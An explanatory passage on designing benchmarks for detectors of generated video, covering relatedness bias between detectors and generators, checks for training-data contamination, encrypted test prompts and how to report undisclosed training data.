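Using two generators from unrelated developers helps to show whether a detector has an advantage on clips from a generator it is related to. Suppose a detector related to generator X scores 85% on X's clips and 75% on generator Y's, while unrelated detectors average 78% and 76%. The related detector scores ten points higher on X's clips than on Y's, but the unrelated detectors score only two points higher, so the other eight points may come from the relationship. Correcting each detector's score with its own real pairs should remove most of this advantage,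 provided the pairs use the same generator.

A model cannot have trained on clips made after its release. *RoboGaze* (2026), a benchmark of generated robot videos, used Wan 2.2 and Veo clips made after the release of every model it tested. It also published exact version identifiers and access dates so that readers can make the same check for later models. *VidRouteBench* released its test prompts only in encrypted form, with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change.

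Real clips need the same check. In *Silencer* (2025), a study of text benchmarks, some models seemed to do unusually badly on machine-written tests only because they had trained on the human-written tests used for comparison, which inflated their scores on those. If a fall detector has trained on public accident videos, an anchor set made from the same videos will overstate its performance on real footage and distort the correction.

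People outside the company that developed a model often can't tell what it was trained on. Of the 33 models in *MVEB* (2026), a benchmark for models that turn videos into lists of numbers, 15 were trained on data from at least one of its tasks, and the developers of another seven disclosed too little to tell. *MVEB* lists the overlap for those seven as unknown, not as zero, and a fall benchmark should do the same for any detector or generator whose training footage is secret.
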